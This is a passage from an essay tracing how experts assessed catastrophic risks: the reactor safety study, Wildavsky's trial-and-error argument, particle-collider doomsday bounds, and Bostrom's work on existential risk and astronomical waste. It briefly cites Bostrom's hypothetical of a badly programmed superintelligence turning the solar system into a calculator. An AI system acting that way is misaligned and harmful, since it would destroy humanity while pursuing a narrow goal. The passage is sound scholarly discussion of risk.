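Nuclear power was also hard to assess with a method that relied on accident records, because it had had hardly any accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The experts it polled put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

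Taken at face value, those numbers amount to 0.0034 expected deaths per reactor per year, about a thousandth of Starr's four deaths for a conventional plant. Nuclear power would lose its advantage only if a reactor's annual chance of the accident were as high as one in 850. The operating record could not rule that out. By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but there would be a 79 percent chance of that even if the annual chance of the accident were one in 850.

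The commission therefore hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a calculation. About 60 people worked on it for three years. They began with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, then asked whether the emergency cooling would work and whether the building would contain the radioactivity. Multiplying the chances along each path gives the probability of a release. For instance, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the building fails one time in 10, a release should happen once in a million years. This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. A fire that disables both the main and backup pumps would make a release much more likely.

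By the time the team finished, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over reactor safety. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning. A graph of disasters by number of deaths showed similar risks from 100 nuclear plants and from meteorites. According to the summary, other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The graph counted only deaths soon after an accident, not those from later cancers. Rasmussen's team declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, and thought a wider section of society should decide.

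After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method of tracing accidents step by step and recommended that regulators use it more. They could not tell whether the final probabilities were too high or too low, because the analysts had handled shared causes of failure poorly but had not allowed for operators improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Lewis and colleagues were sure, however, that the margins of error were much too narrow. They added that no list of possible accidents can be complete, and called the executive summary "a poor description" of the study.

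In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. The commission told its staff that anyone comparing reactors with other hazards must mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates "well below the values set by experience". But it kept the method, and now regards the study as a turning point in reactor safety.

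The biologist Barry Commoner would have objected to the comparison even if the numbers had been right. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (1980), he argued that people should weigh the risk of a thing against the benefit of the same thing. His example was a red lollipop whose dye might cause cancer. The dye does nothing for the person eating it, so even a tiny risk is too much, regardless of whether canoeing is more dangerous. By the same logic, the rarity of deaths from meteorites doesn't show whether a reactor is worth having. This criticism doesn't apply to Starr, who at least tried to measure benefits.

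People continued to judge new technology against ordinary death rates after critics had objected to the comparison. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, an article from the Manhattan Institute described the toll as "barely visible against the canvas of natural hazards".

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and he defended its position in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written four days after the accident. He argued that people learn by making mistakes, and that requiring a guarantee against error before each trial would rule out anything new, as it would have ruled out the steam engine.

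Wildavsky thought, as Barnett did decades later, that machines become safe through use, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. He added that ruling out every imaginable harm in advance takes a lot of resources, because imaginable harms far outnumber real ones.

Wildavsky described two ways of coping with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, while resilience means recovering from harm after it occurs. He wanted to use both, but to rely much more on resilience. A country with several sources of energy, for example, can cope if any one of them fails, even if nobody foresaw the failure. He thought that trying to prevent every harm uses up the money and skill people need when something unexpected happens. He also thought it leaves large organizations in charge, and that their mistakes are uniform and slow to correct.

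Wildavsky developed the theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a sociologist's review, quotes his standard for judging a technology, "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm'". Avoiding a risk can kill people, just as taking it can. If a regulator delays a useful drug, some patients die who would have lived, but they don't appear in accident statistics because nobody can identify them.

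Wildavsky also argued that richer is safer. Wealth buys better food, safer housing and more visits to the doctor, so a rule that makes people poorer also makes some of them die sooner. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarizes his test by saying that safety rules "must save more people than they kill". A 1980 Cato Institute article shows the scale of spending that worried people who argued this way. Regulating 571 suspected workplace carcinogens at $96 million each would cost $55 billion a year, and strict control of water pollution would bring the total to $205 billion, about a tenth of the American economy. If, for illustration, every $10 million of lost income caused one extra death, the carcinogen rules would have to prevent more than 5,500 deaths a year to save more people than they killed.

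The principle is right, but it is very uncertain how many deaths a given loss of income causes. Countries become healthier as they grow rich, but Utah had a much higher life expectancy than Nevada despite being poorer, so a little extra income may matter less than how people live.

Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short countered that some of the credit belongs to governments that monitored public health and acted early, which is anticipation. Short also complained that counting net benefits ignores who gets them, and an improved average is unlikely to give much comfort to people who may die from someone else's experiment.

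### When Wildavsky allowed anticipation

Wildavsky supported some precautions. In the 1979 letter, he favored guarding in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and relying on resilience for the rest. He would also have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because its failure would then have affected everybody. By 1988, he preferred anticipation only where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he argued, prevention might do more harm than good.

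In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had earlier considered a case that bears more directly on extinction, a society in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But because the nightmares that might happen are potentially limitless, they added, a society could let an avoidable disaster overwhelm it or exhaust its resources on disasters that were never coming.

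These conditions conflict when a danger is both irreversible and poorly understood. The 1988 rule favours resilience because the danger is hard to predict, while the 1978 remark favours anticipation because nobody could recover from it. The 1978 remark is more convincing in this case. Wildavsky preferred resilience under uncertainty because people can repair damage they failed to foresee, and that reason doesn't apply if the damage is permanent. Society could still exhaust itself by acting on every story about the end of the world, so it still needs to decide which stories are credible.

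### An error with no survivors

Even the worst reactor accident in these debates would have left people alive to learn from it, but extinction would not. Starr's method cannot measure the risk of extinction from past deaths per hour of exposure, because a hazard that can only kill everyone causes no deaths until extinction happens. Its death rate also cannot settle at a level that survivors accept, because no one would survive.

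The death rate from disease could also be applied directly to extinction. Suppose a government tolerated an extinction risk of 1 percent a year because people already live with about that much risk from illness. Humanity would then have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If the government cut the risk by Starr's factor of 1,000 because it is involuntary, humanity could expect to survive another 100,000 years. At today's population, the lower risk amounts to 82,000 expected deaths a year, which is small compared with 62 million ordinary deaths. Someone who counts only deaths might well accept it, but someone who shares Parfit's view of the future would see a 0.1 percent chance per century of losing nearly everything, and could not use ordinary death rates to decide whether that was acceptable.

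Wildavsky's own theory has a similar problem. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. For example, an economy adapts when firms go bankrupt, and towns avoid an experiment that failed elsewhere. The rule fails for extinction, which leaves no survivors to adapt. Short raised a related worry that the environment may have tipping points beyond which recovery is impossible. A central dispute later arose over whether advanced AI is a hazard of this kind or one whose mistakes people could still correct.

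Trial and error can be defended even for a very dangerous technology, because small accidents may come first. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses" for this reason, and people can learn a great deal from near misses. But small accidents are a useful guide only if they resemble the large one and come before it. If the danger appears only above some threshold, a long run of harmless trials below it gives little reassurance.

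He also thought that extra caution about severe harms counts their severity twice, because a risk assessment already multiplies the chance of each outcome by how bad it is. This is correct if the assessment uses the right measure of how bad each outcome is. Death rates are the right measure for extinction only if extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it involves, which is disputed.

Wildavsky recognized the consequence: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." The NRC had just warned against having much confidence in theoretical estimates of accidents too rare to check against experience, and there is no experience of human extinction to check such estimates against. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller avoided this problem by assuming the worst about every nuclear reaction and showing that the air still would not burn. Their approach requires enough knowledge of the physics to identify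 the worst case.

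## 1999 to 2013: particle colliders and the idea of existential risk

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York finished building the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the matter that filled the universe in its first microsecond. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Since nobody had run such a machine before, there were no accident statistics, so physicists looked for evidence in space instead.

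The worry began with an article in *Scientific American*. A reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether the collider at Brookhaven might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that the collider might conceivably create "strangelets", tiny lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He said a strangelet disaster wasn't plausible either. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, doubts that this comforted many nonscientists. The *Sunday Times* soon reported that the machine could destroy the Earth, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

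### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues easily ruled out black holes. Even at the densities inside the collider, gravity would be about 10²² times weaker than the force that holds nuclei together, far too weak to make matter collapse into one.

Another concern was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might shift it to a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding throughout the history of the universe. The astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened close enough for their effects to reach us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the chance that it would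 be the first to trigger a decay was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Jaffe and colleagues gave most of their attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down, while strange matter also contains a third kind. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. This would require four things:

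1. Strange matter is stable in bulk.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous.
3. Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.
4. The lumps have a negative charge, because a positive lump would repel the nuclei it needed to absorb.

Physicists considered each of these unlikely, and the last two especially so.

### What the Moon's survival proves

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions on its surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. A committee at Berkeley had used this argument in 1978 to dismiss a similar concern about an earlier accelerator, the Bevalac. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 60 billion times a second, or some 10²⁸ times in five billion years.

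These cosmic-ray collisions differ from RHIC's. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and few cosmic rays have enough energy to match the collider. Anything a cosmic ray produces on the Moon also moves at high speed and may break up before it stops, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The bound on the risk therefore depends on assumptions about strangelets. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it ranged from 2 in 100 billion under the least cautious assumptions to 1 in 100,000 under the most cautious.

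In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz estimated an upper limit on the risk by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If such collisions could produce dangerous strangelets, some would be slow enough to eventually end up in new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which implied a risk below 2 in 100 million over the ten years.

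Both arguments have loopholes. The Moon's survival does not show that RHIC is safe if strangelets form only from gold, at RHIC's energies or higher and at rest. The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay before they can reach a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more loopholes, though he noted that none of them weakened the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible. Jaffe and colleagues said they relied mainly on those reasons.

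### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population:

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120 \text{ expected deaths}.$$

Brookhaven's most cautious bound implies 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it obvious that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He also argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number, because people are usually risk-averse and because killing *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as killing one. So if 120 certain deaths would be unacceptable, a risk of killing everyone that amounts to 120 expected deaths would be too.

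Kent's figures are correct, although the published version of his paper gave Brookhaven's most cautious bound at twice its correct value, an error he corrected in 2015. He counts a risk as negligible only if it amounts to much less than one expected death, so its probability must be well below 1 in 6 billion. Brookhaven's most relaxed bound, which gives 0.12 expected deaths, comes closest to passing this test.

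Some of the physicists' reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the true risk were as high as their bound, the Earth would have about a 63 percent chance of being destroyed in that time. In their first draft, the Brookhaven physicists wrote that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such comments after Kent complained, and added that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first draft.

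Kent later suggested how the mistake might have happened. On Brookhaven's most cautious assumptions, a chance *p* of disaster at RHIC implies that cosmic rays have produced about 100,000*p* dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would still exist is then

$$e^{-100{,}000\,p}.$$

If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's survival would have been almost impossible. But if the probability of destruction, *p*, is 1 in 100,000, the Moon had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is no surprise. To exclude a risk with the usual 95 percent confidence, the upper bound on *p* would have to be three times as high.

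The figure of 120 deaths for RHIC is based on a bound, the highest risk the evidence allows, and is not a forecast. Kent stressed that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. He was asking whether the bound was reassuring on its own, and it wasn't. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the team at the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Doing so is standard practice for comparing dangers, though it would be absurd as a forecast.

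Kent also compared the bound with rules for nuclear waste. British policy was to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it fell below one in a million per year, for accidents that might kill about five people. Extinction would kill six billion, so the same number of expected deaths allows an extinction risk of only about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise keep its present numbers for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

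Kent supported counting future lives by citing the British rule that people in the future deserve at least as much protection as people today. But that rule concerns people who will exist and might be harmed. It does not imply that preventing someone's existence is a harm, so anyone who rejects Parfit's view of future lives can accept the rule and keep the risk limit at 10⁻¹⁵.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", which treats a man-made risk of extinction as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet if an industry killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, few would accept the excuse that these were a small fraction of all deaths. His reply works equally well against the claim that extinction hardly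 matters because everyone will die anyway.

Kent's main calculation leaves out the value of what the experiment might achieve. He answered that people would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC even after considering its benefits. That is probably true, but the argument is weaker for his limit of 10⁻¹⁵, as he partly conceded, because basic research may have a better chance than that of leading to something that saves a great many lives. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics makes the more general point that benefits also grow with population. A discovery that slightly improves billions of lives can outweigh a tiny risk to all of them, unless human survival has a special value beyond the lives of individual people.

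### Posner's price for the Earth

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American appeals judge Richard Posner did put a value on the benefits, using the value of a statistical life. This is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. For example, if workers accept $500 less in annual pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $5 million.

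Posner used only $50,000. According to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, he cut the usual figure a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. He then doubled the six billion deaths to account for future lives:

$$2 \times 6 \times 10^{9} \times \$50{,}000 = \$600 \text{ trillion}.$$

Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, so the expected cost of the risk was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting at 3 percent. He valued RHIC's research at $250 million a year, which left a net benefit of $400 million after construction and running costs. Subtracting the cost of the risk gave a net loss of $100 million.

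Posner's answer changes easily with his assumptions. The table varies only two, the value of a life and the chance of disaster. The lower chance is Dar and colleagues' bound, expressed per year.

| Value per life | Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of the risk | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 10 million | $500 million | −$100 million |
| $50,000 | 1 in 500 million | $10 million | +$390 million |
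| $5 million | 1 in 10 million | $50 billion | about −$50 billion |
| $5 million | 1 in 500 million | $1 billion | −$600 million |

Parson found none of Posner's reasons for valuing a life at $50,000 persuasive. At $5 million per life, a person would already pay only $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, and less to avoid smaller risks, so lowering the value of a life as well discounts small risks twice.

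Posner's method is better than Kent's at showing what society would give up by closing the collider. But Posner treated an upper bound on the risk as if it were an estimate, and he allowed for future generations only by doubling the number of lives, which left out the long future that Parfit thought mattered most. His figure for the benefits was little more than a guess. He suspected that the true value might be close to zero, and Parson pointed out that at $200 million a year RHIC would not have been worth building even if it were perfectly safe. Parson doubted that anyone would settle the question with such calculations, because the numbers are easy to adjust and the real disagreement is between caution and the pursuit of knowledge.

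### The evidence that survivors see

Kent and Posner both had to take the probabilities from physicists. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned that some of the evidence for those probabilities was biased. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that planets are rarely destroyed. Even if disasters wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, all surviving observers would find that their own planet had a long history of survival.

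One way around this is to study places whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. These observations don't help with vacuum decay, because it would travel at the speed of light and destroy us as soon as we could detect it.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If something were constantly sterilizing regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was hit. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature triggers these disasters at least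 1,000 times as often as colliders would, and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent objected again in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a danger can only destroy planets that already exist, and does so at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of surviving the next billion years. We therefore can't infer anything about the danger from when the Earth formed. The objection is sound for strangelets, black holes and asteroids, but weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. Vacuum decay was the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument. Kent added that even a risk of 10⁻¹² a year was far above what radiation policy would allow.

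Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that their result is no reason to worry less about engineered diseases or nuclear war. Cosmic rays have caused collisions between nuclei for billions of years, which provides evidence about the safety of colliders, but there is no comparable natural evidence for most new technologies.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), once spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments are sometimes wrong. Let *r* be the risk that the calculation gives, *f* the chance that the argument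 is flawed, and *h* the chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,h.$$

The calculation leaves out the second term. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

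A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists may be more careful, but Dar and colleagues' argument has around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. Experts have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

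The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a bias in its safety case. Kent then found an error in their correction, though he had also made a small error of his own. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes at colliders.

The weak point of the formula is *h*, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. Suppose, they say, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they consider it overconfident to assume this without an argument. A physicist could reply that most flaws are harmless, since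 an error such as a wrong unit in a safety report doesn't make the collider dangerous. This is a good reason to choose a low value for *h*, but it hardly justifies one as low as 10⁻³⁰.

A safety case is stronger with several independent arguments, because all of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. The LHC's safety study gave three such arguments about black holes. The first was that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have left charged black holes trapped in the Earth, which has survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

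### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002) had already named dangers of this kind in *Existential Risks*, which classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His examples include nuclear war, engineered viruses, accidents at colliders, and a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator.

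Bostrom used "risk" subjectively, to mean the best estimate people could make at the time. He therefore counted the first atomic explosion as the first human-made existential risk, even though it could not have ignited the atmosphere.

He also claimed that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would therefore have to foresee such a catastrophe and pay to prevent it before there was proof it was coming. Markets would probably do too little, since everyone benefits from prevention whether or not they pay for it.

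The claim about trial and error is partly true by definition, since a disaster people can recover from is not existential. It therefore doesn't show whether a particular technology could cause an existential disaster. Someone who expects people to be able to correct any mistake with AI can agree with everything Bostrom said about trial and error and still deny that AI belongs on the list of existential risks. Bostrom granted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones occur, but he thought most existential risks have no such precedent.

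### Ten trillion lives a second

A year later, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives would be prevented by delays in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, every century of delay would prevent 10²³ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

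This sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity has a chance *q* of surviving to enjoy a future of *T* years, and that a delay of *d* years would raise this chance by Δ. If every year of that future is equally valuable, the delay breaks even when

$$(q + \Delta)(T - d) = qT, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = \frac{\Delta}{q + \Delta}\,T.$$

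Galaxies last billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, *d* is at least 10 million years, because *q* + Δ cannot exceed 1. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive today, and expected AI to end all ordinary death, would need a cut of 0.76 percentage points to justify the same one-year delay.

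The calculation assumes that the delay is safe. If each year of waiting carried even a one in a million chance of extinction, humanity would almost certainly not survive a delay of 10 million years. Each year of waiting would then do about 1,000 times more harm through the risk of extinction than through postponing the future. So Bostrom's argument supports whatever makes survival most likely, which could sometimes mean going faster.

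Bostrom noted that the conclusion also changes if only existing people count. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster he put in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. But if new technology might give people alive today extremely long lives, they have a strong reason to want it before they die. They would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age. Bostrom worked out this problem in detail in 2026.

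In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom returned to the impersonal view with more modest assumptions. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Reducing the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them in expectation.

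Many people feel that something has gone wrong when such a tiny probability outweighs so much. Critics raised one version of this objection against Ord and colleagues' work on colliders. They argued that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so if tiny chances of enormous losses count, perhaps nobody should ever drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

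That answers the pencil example, but not cases where there is a slight reason to think the danger lies on one side. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project with one chance in 10¹⁵ of preventing extinction is worth ten lives, but nobody can tell a chance of one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁰. By Ord and colleagues' formula, any estimate that small is much more likely to rest on a mistake than to be right. The objection is therefore strong against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on humanity's chances outweighs everything else, but weak against his example of a full percentage point, which is no smaller than many risks that doctors and engineers routinely deal with. Rejecting that example would mean rejecting another part of the argument, most likely the assumption that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short.

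## 2011 to 2022: has technology made humanity safer?

In 2011 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch published *The Beginning of Infinity*, which argues that people can solve any problem as long as they can still correct their mistakes. The history of mortality seems to support this. Early death has become far rarer over the past two centuries, largely because of new knowledge and technology, and optimists about AI often cite that record. But the same technology might have made human extinction more likely.

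### Two centuries of falling death rates

A child born in 1800 could expect to live about 29 years. World life expectancy reached 46 years in 1950 and 73 in 2024. Much of the improvement came from fewer children dying. About 43 percent of those born in 1800 died before age five, compared with 3.7 percent at the death rates of 2023. Few countries kept good records in 1800, so the oldest figures are rough, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by bad records.

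Famine has declined too. In the 1870s famines killed around 20 million people, mostly in China and India. In the 2010s they probably killed fewer than a million, out of a population more than five times as large. Modern farming can feed everyone, but governments and armies can still starve people. The deadliest famine on record interrupted the decline around 1960, when China's government took grain from starving villages based on invented harvest figures and punished officials who reported the truth. War has since brought famine back to Sudan and Gaza.

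The trend in accident risk depends on how it is measured. Road crashes in the United States killed 24 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 and 1.3 in 2023, a fall of about 95 percent. But Americans now drive nearly 20 times as far per person as in 1921, so their yearly chance of dying on the road is about the same as it was then, though less than half its 1930s peak.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the decline in mortality is due to technology. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People at the same level of income were living longer than before, which Preston attributed largely to medicine and public health. A study led by the World Health Organization in 2024 credited vaccines with saving 154 million lives in 50 years, and with 40 percent of the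 fall in infant mortality. Economists disagree more about clean water. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that it caused nearly half of the decline in mortality in big American cities between 1900 and 1936, but later researchers who corrected the data found a much smaller effect.

### Deutsch on correcting mistakes

Deutsch argues from physics that if no law of nature forbids something, the only obstacle to achieving it is not knowing how. People must once have frozen to death beside wood they could have burned, because nobody had worked out how to light a fire. On this view, every evil, including deaths from disease and asteroid impacts, comes from a lack of knowledge. Knowledge grows when people guess at answers, criticize the guesses and discard the bad ones. As long as they can keep doing this, they can correct any mistake. Deutsch suggests that the most basic moral rule may be never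 to destroy the means of correcting errors.

Deutsch therefore rejects the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He argues that most civilizations that collapsed lacked knowledge that would have saved them, and that a society that stops inventing will be helpless against the next unforeseen danger. He also dismisses the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate, in *Our Final Century* (2003), that civilization has only an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He regards any such forecast as prophecy, because the outcome depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet.

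This is a good argument against halting all progress but a poor one for going ahead with any particular technology, because a solvable problem can still kill people before anyone solves it. Deutsch accepts that nothing guarantees success. His own rule also supports caution about extinction, because extinction would destroy the means of correcting errors. If unforeseeable knowledge makes a forecast of 50 percent worthless, it also makes a forecast of 1 percent worthless, so his argument doesn't show that the risk is low.

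### Pinker on false alarms

The psychologist Steven Pinker gathered much of the good news about mortality in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which has a chapter on existential threats. Pinker took nuclear war and climate change seriously, but thought that dwelling on the many ways humanity might end is itself harmful. Exaggerated fears of Soviet strength helped drive the nuclear arms race, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. People who believe humanity is doomed may also stop trying to solve its problems.

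Pinker also distrusted the probabilities, because anyone can invent stories of doom and people tend to think an outcome more likely when they can picture more ways for it to happen. Giving each story a small made-up chance and adding the chances together produces an alarming total with no evidence behind it.

That warning is fair, and it applies to some of the best-known estimates of existential risk. But a danger can be real even if fear of it does harm, and an unprecedented danger has no track record. Even events that have happened can be hard to classify. In 2017 Pinker accepted a bet offered by Rees, who had predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. When the deadline passed, nobody could say who had won, because scientists disagreed about whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

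### How long could humanity last without technology?

Deutsch points out that without clothes, heating and shelter, he would die of exposure on a winter night in Oxford. Individual people are very fragile without technology, but the species is much tougher.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out a limit on natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from how long humans have already survived. If the chance of natural extinction is *M* each year, the probability of surviving *T* years is

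$$(1-M)^T \approx e^{-MT}.$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If *M* were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so *M* is almost certainly lower. If *M* were 1 in 87,000, the probability would be 10 percent, so *M* is probably lower than that. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, so by the same reasoning *M* is probably below 1 in 870,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect these limits.

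For most of that time people had stone tools and probably a life expectancy of around 30 years, which means about 3 percent of them died each year. Even at the limit of 1 in 87,000, the yearly risk of human extinction was more than 2,000 times smaller than a person's yearly risk of dying.

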